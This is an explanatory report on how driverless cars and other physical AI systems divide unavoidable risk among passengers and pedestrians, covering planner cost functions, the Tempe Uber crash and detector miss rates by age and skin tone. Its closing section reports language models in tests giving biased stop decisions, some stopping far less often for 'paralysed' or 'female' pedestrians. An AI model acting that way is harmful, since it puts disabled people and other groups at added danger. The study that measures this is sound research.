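# How physical AI systems distribute unavoidable risk among the people around them

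## What residual risk is and how a machine comes to share it out

A physical AI system is a machine that uses artificial intelligence to sense and act in the physical world, such as a driverless car, delivery robot or drone. These machines move among people and can hurt them. Developers reduce the danger with better sensors, backup brakes, lower speeds and extensive testing. Residual risk is the danger that remains once they have taken every reasonable safety measure.

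That danger falls on particular people, such as the passenger, a pedestrian at the kerb, a cyclist alongside or an oncoming driver. How much each person bears depends partly on the machine's design. An allocation rule is any rule that determines how a system divides risk among people. A developer may write the rule down, but often it is implicit and unnoticed in settings that engineers chose for some other reason.

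### Why the danger never reaches zero

More engineering can reduce crashes caused by broken parts or faulty code, but some crashes would happen even to a perfect machine. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014) describes a car waiting at a traffic signal, with queued vehicles on every side, as a distracted truck driver approaches from behind. Even if the car has complete information about its surroundings and reacts instantly, the truck will hit it. Roboticists call this an inevitable collision state, because every path open to the machine ends in a collision. A robot can try to avoid such states only by predicting what everything around it will do. It can't predict pedestrians, human drivers or deer exactly, so planners use probabilities, which leaves some risk that an unlikely movement will cause a collision.

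*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), written by engineers at the driving-technology company Mobileye, reaches the same conclusion by considering motorway driving. A car with other cars on all sides cannot guarantee that none of them will hit it. Any highway with more than two lanes produces that situation, and a ban on entering it "amounts to staying in the parking lot". The paper therefore sets a weaker goal, a car that never causes an accident and can absorb other drivers' reasonable mistakes. Under its mathematical model, a road could have no accidents at all if everyone on it kept to the same rules and assumptions.

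### Measuring each person's share

Krügel (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, points out that engineers tend to use "risk" to mean the probability of a collision, while decision theorists usually mean that probability weighted by severity. The choice of definition can change which road seems less risky. Roundabouts have more accidents than ordinary junctions, but fewer serious ones because traffic moves more slowly. They are therefore riskier by the engineers' definition but may well be less risky by the decision theorists'.

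Expected harm follows the decision theorists. It is the probability of a collision multiplied by how badly the collision would injure the person concerned. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, illustrates the arithmetic with a nuclear reactor: a 0.01% chance of a meltdown that would kill 10,000 people has an expected cost of one life. A car's manoeuvre can end in several ways, so the products have to be added up. Goodall's 2014 paper writes the sum as

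f(X) = Σ s(x) · P(x | X)

where X is a candidate path, x is one of its possible outcomes, s(x) is the severity of that outcome and P(x | X) is its probability if the car takes that path. Goodall regards the probabilities as the hard part technically and the severities as the hard part morally, since somebody has to put death, injury and bent metal on one scale.

Expected harm needs a separate figure for each person, because a single total for the manoeuvre does not show who bears it. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) stress in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* that a cyclist and a motorist in the same collision do not suffer the same injuries. The parties can also differ in what they know, as when a car overtaking through another driver's blind spot has an excellent view of that driver, who cannot see it.

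### From sensor to brake

A driving system turns measurements into movement in five stages. Sensing gathers raw data. Detection finds and labels objects, and the model that detects people is called a pedestrian detector. Prediction estimates where each object will go next. Planning, done by the motion planner, picks the car's path and speed. Control turns the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands.

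A 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, left an unusually detailed public record of these stages. An Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the car carried a lidar (a laser range-finder), eight radars and eleven cameras, and radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The detection software switched its label for her several times, between vehicle, bicycle and "other". Each switch discarded the record of her movement, which the prediction stage needed, so the software kept predicting that she was either stationary or travelling along the next lane. It did not register an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact.

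Such a system divides risk among people at three points, one of which is detection. A planner cannot leave room for someone the detector has missed, so if a detector overlooks some groups more often than others, those groups face more danger whatever the later stages do. The Tempe software never labelled the woman a pedestrian. Its design made no allowance for people who cross away from a crosswalk, and the added risk could only fall on them.

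The planner's trade-offs are another. A motion planner scores candidate paths with a formula called a cost function and picks the path with the lowest score. Goodall's 2016 paper reproduces an example from a Google patent, in which a car has stopped behind a truck that blocks its view of the traffic signal. Moving to the left lane would restore the view but carry a small risk of a crash. The patent assigns 100,000 points to hitting a pedestrian, 20,000 to colliding with an oncoming vehicle and 10 to losing a useful camera view. It then multiplies each figure by the event's probability, so a 0.001% chance of hitting the pedestrian adds 1 point, the same as a 10% chance of losing the camera view. Goodall warns that the figures are only examples and may never have been used in a car. But any planner of this type needs figures of some kind, and they determine how much danger to one person it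 will accept for another person's safety or for a better view of the signal.

Operators also distribute risk by choosing where and when to run their vehicles, because a fleet exposes the people who live, walk and cycle in its area. Uber limited its Tempe tests to 45 mph and kept them off highways and out of heavy rain and snow, but it set no limit on driving in the dark. In November 2026 the US road safety regulator opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus violations, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). An operator with that problem could rewrite the software. It could also keep its cars off school routes at the start and end of the school day, which would change who encounters the cars.

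### Everyday driving and the crash dilemma

Public discussion of driverless cars has mostly concerned a different sort of choice, such as when a child runs out in front of a car near a tunnel entrance and the car can either hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger. This is a version of the trolley problem, a philosophers' thought experiment about whether to divert a runaway tram from five people towards one.

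Goodall's 2016 paper treats trolley cases as useful for revealing flaws in a proposed rule. For example, a car that always maximised total safety would, if it had to hit one of two motorcyclists, aim for the one wearing a helmet, and many people would find that unfair. But trolley cases offer only two options where a real car has many, and they assume perfect knowledge and certain outcomes. They are also rare, which lets critics dismiss the whole subject. In the 2009 US figures that Goodall tabulated earlier, one vehicle was in a crash for every 160,000 miles driven, and one was in a fatal crash for every 65 million.

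Goodall instead proposes risk management, which means estimating the size and likelihood of each bad outcome, comparing the options, and defending how the result distributes danger. It applies to a car's position in its lane, the room it gives pedestrians and its distance from the vehicle in front. These choices come up on every trip, and each carries a small chance of a crash. When software makes them the same way across a fleet, a slight imbalance in how they distribute risk leads to actual crashes. Goodall also favors the method because investigators can trace the calculation after an accident, engineers can adjust it, and it always recommends some action. A car that follows a strict ranking of duties might accelerate for a 1% chance of avoiding another vehicle, when braking would have caused only a mild bump.

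Following distance shows how much can hang on one setting. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues derive the smallest gap at which a rear car will not hit the car in front:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, a is the most it might accelerate during that time, b_min is the braking it can be relied on to deliver, and b_max is the hardest braking it expects from the car in front. (If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.) Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with a response time of half a second, a at 2 metres per second squared and b_min at 5. If the designer assumes that the front car brakes at no more than 6, the gap is about 21 metres. If the assumed limit is 8, the gap grows to 29 metres. If the front car could stop dead, the gap is 54 metres, and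 Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that traffic would not flow normally under that extreme assumption. A shorter gap exposes the people in both cars to more risk if the front driver brakes harder than the designer assumed, while a longer one holds up everybody behind. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who work at Mobileye, want regulators to set these values.

A car's speed past parked cars works the same way. At 30 mph, a car braking at 7 metres per second squared needs about 13 metres to stop, not counting reaction time; at 20 mph it needs under 6. The slower speed protects a child who steps out from between two vans, but lengthens the passengers' journey. Moving out from the parked cars also helps the child, but adds some risk for oncoming traffic. Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026) reports that US regulators are examining whether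 Tesla's driverless taxis exceed the posted limits near schools.

Himmelreich (2018), in *Why mundane situations are more complex for self-driving cars*, also focuses on ordinary traffic. Krügel describes another of Himmelreich's arguments against the trolley cases, that a car with enough control left to pick its victim could probably have avoided the crash. That seems right about many of them, but it does not apply to lane position, where the car has full control and still cannot avoid putting someone in some danger.

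### Why braking does not settle it

A common reply is that a car in doubt should just brake. Krügel describes a careful version of this argument by Davnall, who argued in 2020 that vehicle dynamics make emergency braking the best response to any unavoidable crash, so the car never has to choose between victims. Goodall had argued earlier that braking combined with a swerve often works better at highway speeds.

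Even if Davnall is right about emergencies, the argument does not cover everyday driving. Hard braking can give the passengers whiplash, and it raises the chance that the vehicle behind will hit the car. Choosing how sharply to brake therefore divides risk between the people in front, the people inside and the people following. The car's position in its lane also divides risk, and braking does not remove the need to choose one.

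Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, asked 18 experts on automated vehicles about overtaking a cyclist. The passenger is due at an important meeting, the cyclist is travelling at half the car's speed, and the opposite lane is empty, but a double yellow line forbids crossing into it. The experts consistently put safety first but were flexible about crossing the line. A developer has to decide in advance, for every car, what a human driver would decide on the spot and perhaps differently the next day.

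The next case adds traffic in the opposite lane. The figures below are invented and give the expected harm to each person, in arbitrary units, for three positions the car could take as it passes.

| Position of the car (invented example) | Cyclist | Passenger | Oncoming driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: close to the cyclist | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| B: in between | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| C: close to the oncoming traffic | 1 | 5 | 4 |

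No position is best for all three people.

### The rule inside the settings

A car's software distributes risk even if its developer never considered how risk should be shared. If the software keeps the car in the centre of the lane because that makes steering simple, that choice still affects how risk is divided between a cyclist the car passes and the other people nearby.

Uber's braking settings were a rule of this kind. When avoiding a collision called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or for a very abrupt change in braking, the system waited one second while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. Uber told the NTSB it feared that false alarms would cause violent, needless manoeuvres. If the permitted braking still could not prevent the collision after that second, the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently, rather than braking hard to reduce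 the impact. Uber was counting on the operator, who had been looking down at a phone for most of the last six seconds before the crash. Needless hard braking endangers the people in the car and the traffic behind it, while late braking endangers whoever is in front. The delay therefore favoured the people in the car and behind it, whether or not anyone at Uber saw it that way. After the crash, the company changed the system to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when it could only reduce the impact.

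A planner that counts only the risk to its own car also follows a rule for distributing risk. Tolksdorf and colleagues ran 683 simulated traffic scenarios with different cost functions. At one junction, a planner that counted only the car's own risk turned left ahead of the other traffic, while one that counted everybody's risk waited. Overall, counting everybody's risk raised the risk to the car by 7.5 to 8.7 percent and cut the risk to each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 percent. The other vehicles in these simulations did not react to the car, so the percentages may not hold on a real street. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) reports a shift in the same direction, with risk moving from vulnerable road users (those not enclosed in a vehicle) to the car when an "ethical" setting replaced a "selfish" one.

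Risk management can produce unfair outcomes even when it counts everyone's risk, a weakness Goodall acknowledges. Another Google patent describes a car in the middle lane with a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. To reduce total harm, it moves slightly away from the truck and towards the small car. Over millions of miles, truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes and drivers of small cars slightly more, though none of them agreed to this. Goodall sees the same problem in a planner that leaves a longer gap behind vehicles that do unusually severe damage in a collision. Those vehicles tend to be heavy, so the extra crashes would involve smaller, cheaper cars. If mostly poorer people drive those cars, a setting meant only to improve safety would leave them worse off.

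## Tests of pedestrian detectors by age, sex and skin tone

Researchers test whether pedestrian detectors miss some groups more often than others by running them on street photographs in which human annotators have marked the people, then counting which people the detectors missed. In these tests, detectors miss children much more often than adults. The results for skin tone are weaker and conflicting, and the best-known figure no longer held after the researchers who reported it revised their work.

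### Counting the people a detector misses

A detector draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each person it finds, and gives the box a confidence score. Researchers then compare its boxes with the annotators' boxes. They divide the area that two boxes share by the total area that the two cover together. If the result is above 50%, the person usually counts as detected. The miss rate is the share of people actually present whom the detector fails to mark:

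MR = FN / (TP + FN)

Here TP (true positives) is the number of people detected and FN (false negatives) is the number missed. If 100 children appear in a set of images and the detector finds 56 of them, its miss rate for children is 44%.

The equal opportunity difference is the gap between two groups in the share of people correctly detected:

EOD = Pr(detected | group A) − Pr(detected | group B) = MR_B − MR_A

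A detector that misses 44% of children (group A) and 24% of adults (group B) detects 56% and 76% of them, a difference of 56 − 76, or −20 percentage points. The minus sign means the detector finds children less often. Some researchers subtract in the opposite order, so the gaps below are given without a sign, and the text states which group is detected less often.

Neither measure counts false alarms, because they can't be assigned to an age group or sex. When a detector mistakes a lamp post for a pedestrian, for example, the error involves no actual person.

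### The first skin-tone measurements

Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern began this line of research with *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019). They used BDD100K, a large collection of images taken from cars in New York and the San Francisco Bay Area. They divided the pedestrians into lighter-skinned (types 1 to 3) and darker-skinned (types 4 to 6) groups using the Fitzpatrick scale, which grades how readily skin burns in sunlight. Annotators couldn't label small figures consistently, so the researchers kept only people whose bounding box covered at least 10,000 pixels. That left 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people in the validation set, the images held back for testing.

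The study scored detectors by average precision, which combines the share of people a detector finds with the share of its boxes that are correct. Scores were consistently higher for lighter-skinned people, by 4 to 10 points. Eight ready-made detectors averaged 59.2 for lighter-skinned people and 54.6 for darker-skinned people. The gap remained when the researchers excluded people who were partly hidden, and also in daytime images. It reversed at night, but the night images contained only 15 darker-skinned people.

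Most of the gap depends on how accurately the detector must draw its box. When a correct box needed 75% overlap, the averages were 67.1 for lighter-skinned people and 55.9 for darker-skinned people. At 50% overlap, they were 92.0 and 91.4. The detectors therefore found both groups about equally well but placed their boxes less accurately around darker-skinned people. That could still matter if a planner relies on a person's exact position, but it is a less serious failure than failing to detect the person.

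The sample was also too small to confirm a gap of this size, as Wilson and colleagues themselves calculated. For one detector tested on n people, they put the margin of error at

√(ln(1/δ) / n)

where δ is the accepted chance of being wrong, here 5%. For 100 people the margin is about 17 points, and for 387 it is between 8 and 9. To confirm a true gap of 5 points they would have needed about 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned people, which brings the two margins down to about 1.6 and 2.7 points. They knew of no academic driving dataset with that many large, clear pedestrians. They took some reassurance from seeing the same pattern in many models and in the larger training set, and they narrowed part of it by changing the weights used in training. But eight models that agree about the same 100 people still provide evidence about only 100 people.

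### Children and women

In the same year, *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019) tested 33 older detectors, nearly all from before deep learning took over the field, on 589 pedestrians in the INRIA collection of urban photographs. Brandão labelled every person's age and sex by hand. Only 7% of the pedestrians, about 40, were children. Of the 33 detectors, 27 missed children more often than adults, including all of the 24 best. Among those 24, the miss rate for children was on average 1.4 times the rate for adults. Most of the detectors also missed women slightly more often than men, but that difference was small enough to be due to chance.

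The best detector in Brandão's test missed children nearly twice as often as adults, one of the wider gaps in the test, but it still found more children than the next-best detector. A company that chose a detector only by the size of this gap could therefore end up with one that misses more children.

In the largest test of age so far, *Unveiling the Blind Spots* (2023, later revised), Li, Sarro and colleagues tested eight deep-learning detectors: four general models that recognise many kinds of object and four specialised for pedestrians. The 8,311 test images came from four datasets: CityPersons, the day and night halves of EuroCity Persons, and BDD100K. Two annotators independently labelled pedestrians by sex and as children or adults, and a third person settled disagreements. They labelled only people at least 50 pixels tall and mostly unobstructed, because age is hard to judge in anything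 smaller.

On average, the detectors missed 43.89% of children and 23.75% of adults, a gap of 20.14 percentage points. Every detector missed a larger share of children than adults on every dataset, and the difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations. Results varied widely between detectors.

| Detector | Type | Adults missed (%) | Children missed (%) | Lighter-skinned people missed (%) | Darker-skinned people missed (%) |
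|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | general | 12.6 | 42.5 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| RetinaNet | general | 14.4 | 44.3 | 8.3 | 4.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | general | 5.2 | 26.1 | 5.9 | 3.3 |
| Cascade R-CNN | general | 5.1 | 26.6 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| ALFNet | pedestrian | 36.6 | 53.5 | 42.6 | 44.0 |
| CSP | pedestrian | 37.7 | 50.4 | 61.4 | 64.8 |
| MGAN | pedestrian | 33.6 | 46.5 | 52.9 | 54.9 |
| PRNet | pedestrian | 44.7 | 61.3 | 59.7 | 59.4 |

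Cascade R-CNN missed children five times as often as it missed adults, compared with 1.4 times as often for PRNet. PRNet missed more than twice as many children as Cascade R-CNN, even though it appears much fairer by that ratio.

The images contained 19,524 adults and only 591 children, so Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with random samples of the adults, down to a fifth of the original number. The gap between adults and children hardly changed, so the imbalance in the test set doesn't explain it. The researchers couldn't tell from this test whether a shortage of children in the training images caused the gap, because the detectors were already trained.

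The detectors' miss rate rose from 18.8% during the day to 37.7% at night for adults, and from 41.3% to 63.2% for children. The night figure for children is rough because the night portion of EuroCity Persons contained only 68 of them. Rain also raised the miss rates but left the gap between children and adults almost unchanged.

In daylight, the detectors missed women and men at nearly the same average rate, 17.3% and 17.2%. At night, they missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men. All eight detectors missed women more often than men at night, and the difference was statistically significant for six of them. The overall averages, 21.5% for women and 20.3% for men, obscure the larger gap at night.

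### The skin-tone gap that disappeared

The first version of this study appeared in August 2023 under a different title, *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*. It reported that detectors were 7.52% less accurate for darker-skinned people than for lighter-skinned ones. A King's College London press release, *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023), repeated the figure and added that the bias grew significantly in low light and low contrast. The Next Web covered the study two days later in *Autonomous cars worse at detecting children and dark-skinned pedestrians, study finds* (2023). The OECD's international register of AI incidents also lists the finding, under the title *Study Finds AI Bias in Autonomous Vehicle Pedestrian Detection Systems* (2023).

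In the later version, the average miss rate is 30.15% for lighter-skinned people and 29.71% for darker-skinned people. The 0.44-point gap is not statistically significant and runs in the opposite direction from the gap in the earlier version. Three of the four general detectors missed lighter-skinned people significantly more often, by 2.2 to 3.9 points, while none of the four pedestrian detectors showed a significant difference. The night-time gap also changed and is now 3.16 points, again with lighter-skinned people missed more often, but it is not significant either.

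Both versions describe eight detectors and just over 8,000 images, and both put the gap between adults and children at about 20 points. Averaging differently could not have produced the new skin-tone result, because in the later table no detector's miss rate for darker-skinned people is more than 3.4 points above its rate for lighter-skinned people. Either the measurements for individual detectors changed or the method of counting did. The introduction to one revised draft still listed skin tone among the significant biases, then gave the 0.44-point gap two sentences later. By the time the work was presented at a software engineering conference in June 2025, its title was *Bias behind the Wheel* (2025), which does not mention skin.

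The 7.52% figure should therefore be dropped. The later result fits Wilson and colleagues' data better than it first appears, because Li and colleagues used the 3,513 skin-tone labels that Wilson's team had made for the BDD100K training images and counted a person as detected at 50% overlap, the level at which Wilson's team had also found almost no gap. Both results cover only people who appear large in the image, because nobody could label the skin tone of smaller figures.

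Tests on other photographs gave different results. Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024), in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, tested DETR, a transformer-based detector, on FACET, a collection of 32,000 images made for fairness tests. Over the whole collection, DETR found the lightest-skinned people most often and the darkest-skinned least often. When the researchers kept only images in which everybody had the same skin tone, DETR did better on darker-skinned people by every measure except its confidence. They then used CARLA, a driving simulator, to change the pedestrian while keeping the street the same. Skin tone and sex made little difference, possibly because the simulated pedestrians showed only their faces and hands, while the detector seemed to respond to the whole body. But the simulator had so few characters that only one represented each skin tone in the comparison.

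### Pose and the confidence setting

A pedestrian's posture and the direction they are facing also affect whether a detector finds them. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors, including three versions of the recent YOLOv12, on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. The sample was far larger than those in the studies of age and skin tone because software could work out each person's pose from body joints that annotators had already marked.

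Averaged over the detectors, the miss rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for people with their legs together than for people in mid-stride or with a bent knee, and 4.9 points higher for people with straight arms than for those with a bent elbow. The miss rate for people seen from the side was 3.0 points higher than for people facing the car and 6.3 points higher than for people facing away. People crossing the road are usually side-on to an approaching car, and they are the most likely to be in its path. Hiding a joint of the lower body, as happens when a pedestrian stands behind a parked car, raised the miss rate by 21.1 points on average, compared with 12.2 for the upper body and 4.7 for the head.

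The size of these gaps depends on the confidence threshold the developer chooses. A system normally discards detections that score below the threshold, to avoid braking for shadows and signs. Without a threshold, the small version of YOLOv12 missed 5.9% of pedestrians, but with a threshold of 0.75 it missed 62%. For the large version, the same change widened the gap between people with their legs together and everyone else from 4.6 to 15.7 percentage points. A developer who raises the threshold to spare passengers needless braking therefore also moves risk onto pedestrians, as Uber did with its one-second delay, and some pedestrians bear more of that risk than others.

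Extra training on pedestrian images cut the small YOLOv12 model's gap for leg position from 12.6 points to 6.8 at the 0.75 threshold. But the gap between people seen from the side and people facing away grew from 7.7 points to 11.5.

### Is the child gap only a matter of size?

The gap between children and adults might be due only to how small children look in the image, since every detector has trouble with small figures. A child one metre tall at a distance of 20 metres fills as many pixels from head to foot as a 1.75-metre adult at 35 metres, and a detector might do equally badly with both.

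Li and colleagues favour this explanation. They found that children's bounding boxes tended to be small, as did those of people the detectors missed. This is suggestive, but it isn't a comparison of children with adults of the same height in the image. Pathiraja and colleagues offer better evidence from their simulator, where DETR was worse at detecting small bodies overall but no worse when the pedestrian was close to the car.

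Brandão's result suggests that size does not explain the whole age gap. That test used only near views, partly to separate age from size, and still found a gap. Brandão suggests that detectors may be overfitted to the appearance of adults, who dominate the training images, and that children are harder to recognise because they run, crouch and bend down more. However, near views still include a range of sizes, and the sample of children was very small. Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested whether size explained the gaps they found between poses by repeating their tests on people more than 110 pixels tall, and the gaps barely changed. None of these studies compared children and adults of equal height in the image. Size looks like a large part of the explanation for the age gap, but without that comparison, how much of the gap it leaves unexplained is unknown.

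If detectors miss children because training images contain too few of them, developers should collect more, but if children occupy too few pixels, the remedy is sharper cameras or slower cars. Either cause leaves children at greater risk. Suppose a detector treats all figures of the same height in the image alike and first detects a 1.75-metre adult at 60 metres. It will first detect a one-metre child at about 34 metres. A car travelling at 50 mph and braking at 7 metres per second squared needs about 36 metres to stop, even with no reaction time. It can therefore stop for the adult but not for the child, although the detector is not biased in the narrow sense.

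The published tests may also leave out the hardest cases. Li and colleagues excluded anybody who appeared less than 50 pixels tall in the image. *Descriptor* (2026), which introduces a dataset from thermal cameras, calculates how small a pedestrian can appear when an automatic emergency brake has to recognise them. For a child about a metre tall, the figure is 16.5 pixels on one of its cameras and 23.3 on another. Thermal cameras have their own resolution, so these figures don't transfer directly to ordinary cameras, but they suggest that a brake may need to detect children who appear too small to have been included in the age tests.

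### From one image to a whole encounter

A car's camera takes many pictures each second, so the car gets several chances to find the same child. A miss rate of 44% for children therefore does not mean that a car would fail to notice 44% of the children it met. Those chances help more if the detector's errors are independent, meaning that a miss in one image does not make a miss in the next more likely.

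The average miss rates round to 44% for children and 24% for adults. If errors across five consecutive images are independent, the chance of missing a child in all five is 0.44⁵, or about 1.6%, and the chance of missing an adult in all five is 0.24⁵, or about 0.08%. If the errors are fully correlated, a detector that misses someone in one image misses them in all five, so the chances stay at 44% and 24%.

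| Errors across the five images | Chance of missing a child every time | Chance of missing an adult every time |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.6% | 0.08% |
| Half persistent, half independent | 22% | 12% |
| Fully correlated | 44% | 24% |

The middle row is an invented case in which the detector can never find 22% of the children and 12% of the adults, and its other misses are independent from one image to the next. After five images, it has found almost everyone else, so nearly all the people still undetected are those it can never find.

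In a single image, the detector is 1.8 times as likely to miss the child as the adult. Over five independent images, it is about 21 times as likely to miss the child every time, although both risks are small and the gap between them has shrunk from 20 percentage points to about 1.6.

Real errors must lie somewhere between fully independent and fully correlated. The same coat, darkness or parked car can make the detector miss a child in every image, which makes the errors more correlated. But as Brandão notes, the child grows larger in the picture as the car approaches, so later images are easier than earlier ones. Late detection still reduces the distance left for braking. At ten images a second, five images take half a second, in which a car at 30 mph travels almost seven metres. A planner also needs more than one sighting to predict where someone is going, and the Tempe software failed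 at that prediction.

### Research detectors and commercial cars

Jie Zhang, one of Li's co-authors, argued in the King's College release that manufacturers keep their detection software secret but usually build it on the same open-source systems that researchers test. Zhang was therefore "quite sure" that commercial cars have the same biases.

The absolute miss rates in these tests almost certainly do not carry over to commercial driverless vehicles. Several of the tested detectors missed more than a third of adults who were close and in plain view, and no company could run a driverless taxi with such a detector. Commercial developers can also train on their own images, follow each person from frame to frame, and add lidar and radar. Their systems might still miss children more often than adults, because children are smaller targets for any camera, and companies that collect images on ordinary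 streets will also record fewer children than adults.

Lidar probably reduces the problem without removing it. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) compared detectors that use cameras with detectors that use lidar. The lidar models found more of the pedestrians. The camera models depended more on a person's distance and apparent size, and apparent size is the main suspected reason that detectors miss children more often than adults. But the lidar models had weaknesses too, because they depended more on the pedestrian's speed and recorded attributes. The study did not compare children with adults. Extra sensors also don't help if later software fails to make proper use of what they detect, as happened in Tempe. Tests of whole vehicles with child-sized dummies can be interpreted without knowing which detector the vehicle uses.

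### People missing from the test images

None of these studies gives a miss rate for wheelchair users. Li and colleagues left disability out because annotators could not identify it consistently in images from a car's camera. The survey *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception* (2025) reports that driving datasets under-represent children and people with disabilities.

*No Pedestrian Left Behind* (2026), a project on traffic signals that give slower pedestrians more time to cross, needed images with labels for wheelchair users, older people and children. The researchers knew of only one public dataset with all three, BGVP, and used it to train and compare five detectors, including YOLOv12. Those detectors were meant for traffic signals, so their results do not show how often a driverless car would miss someone in a wheelchair. There is some reason to expect that it would miss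 wheelchair users more often than other pedestrians, because a wheelchair covers or changes the outline of the lower body, the part that mattered most for detection in Khoshkdahan and colleagues' test.

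## Who drivers and driving models stop for

After detecting a pedestrian, a driver or driving system still has to decide whether to let them cross. In US field studies, human drivers gave way less readily to Black pedestrians, men and people who looked homeless, though the gaps varied a good deal between crossings. Some experimental driving systems use general-purpose language models to make such decisions, and in tests several of these models also changed their answers when researchers changed only a detail about the pedestrian. The largest changes came from a small model, and some of those were in the opposite direction to the human pattern.

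### Human drivers at crossings

Researchers isolate drivers' reactions to race by sending matched people to the same crossing in turn. Goddard, Kahn and Adkins did this at a marked crossing without traffic lights in Portland, Oregon (*Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks*, 2015). Three Black and three White men in their twenties, of similar build and in identical clothes, took turns stepping up to the kerb and waiting for a car to stop. Over 88 trials, the Black men waited an average of 9.79 seconds, 32% longer than the White men's 7.40. About two cars passed the Black men before one stopped, compared with one for the White men.

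The gap came mostly from later cars. The first driver stopped in 55.6% of trials with White men and 48.8% of trials with Black men, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But two or more cars passed Black men in 45.2% of trials, compared with 22.2% for White men. Goddard and colleagues suggest that drivers may have copied the car ahead. Because the men stayed on the kerb, Oregon law did not yet require drivers to stop, so the experiment measured courtesy rather than compliance with the law. With only six men in the experiment, how one of them stood or looked at the traffic could explain part of the difference.

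A larger experiment in the same city did not find the longer wait. Kahn, McMahon and colleagues (2017), in *Racial Bias in Drivers' Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks*, sent Black and White men and women to one junction before and after the city painted a crossing there. Before the change, a car stopped in 60 of 319 trials, and drivers treated the groups similarly. After it, a car stopped in 396 of 409 trials, and average waits were nearly equal. However, the first car stopped for 59% of White pedestrians and 49% of Black ones. Drivers who stopped went past the painted stop line in 71% of trials with Black men and 48% with White men.

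Location also mattered in Las Vegas, where one White and one Black woman crossed in a richer and a poorer neighbourhood for *Examining racial bias as a potential factor in pedestrian crashes* (2017). According to Denning's summary in *The Role of Race—and Brain Science—in Pedestrian Fatalities*, there was no significant racial difference at the crossing in the poorer neighbourhood. Because results vary by location, the 32% figure from one crossing in Portland can't be treated as a general rate for US drivers.

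For *Disparities in Pedestrian Crossing and Driver Yielding Behaviors*, Haddad, Podnar and colleagues at the University of Texas filmed ordinary pedestrians instead. They recorded 1,296 hours of video at two junctions in Austin and coded 20,995 crossings, including 3,124 in which a pedestrian and a vehicle interacted. Drivers failed to yield in 13.3% of the 2,767 interactions with complete records. The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate the effect of each trait, including whether the pedestrian was breaking the crossing rules, with the others held constant.

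| Pedestrian, as judged from the video | Increase in the chance that a driver fails to yield | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Black or Brown | 22% | White |
| Male | 22% | female |
| Over 40 | 85% | younger |
| Apparently homeless | 113% | no visible signs of homelessness |

These are relative increases. Before any adjustment, drivers failed to yield to 12.5% of White pedestrians and 16.9% of Black ones. The estimate for homeless people comes from only about 58 encounters, and the coders judged every trait by eye from a distance. The age result is unusual, since most earlier studies reviewed by Haddad and colleagues found no effect.

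Chandra Bhat, who led the project, warns in UT Austin's *Unyielding Bias* (2025) that a driverless car trained on this footage would yield less to the same people. The warning applies to systems that learn by imitating drivers. A language model learns mostly from text, and could pick up associations about groups of people without any record of how drivers treat them.

### One changed detail in a written scene

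*LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces FairYield, a set of tests for such associations. The researchers started with 23,812 street photographs, each with one marked pedestrian, and chose 3,346 in which the person was close to the car and began to cross in the next frame. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, described each scene in at most five sentences. The researchers removed any mention of the pedestrian's sex and discarded descriptions that revealed that the car needed to stop, which left 3,157 scenes.

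Their "all else being equal" test adds one personal detail to a scene and leaves the rest of the text unchanged. For example, the same scene might appear with no detail, a female pedestrian, a male pedestrian, or a pedestrian whose gender is unclear. The researchers did this for sex, ethnicity, religion, disability, age, skin tone and wealth, and for some pairs of traits. They then asked four language models whether the car should stop, and used the answer each model rated more probable. This removes random variation between runs, so any change in the stopping rate must come from the added words.

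| Language model | Size | Typical stopping rate | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 8 billion parameters | about 70% | 10% for "paralysed"; 61% for "female" and 92% with no sex given |
| Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | almost 100% | 95% for "paralysed"; at least 99.6% for every other disability label |
| Mistral | 7 billion | almost 100% | 98% for "female" and 97% for "male"; lower for some disability and age labels |
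| GPT-4o | much larger | almost 100% | about half a point lower for "Muslim", "Christian" and "Sikh" than for "Jewish" |

(Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts during training, and their count is a rough measure of its size.)

Half a percentage point is about 16 of the 3,157 scenes, and most of GPT-4o's other differences were not statistically significant. Qwen-3's answers, however, differed significantly for nearly every pair of labels, and some of its lowest rates were for combinations of traits.

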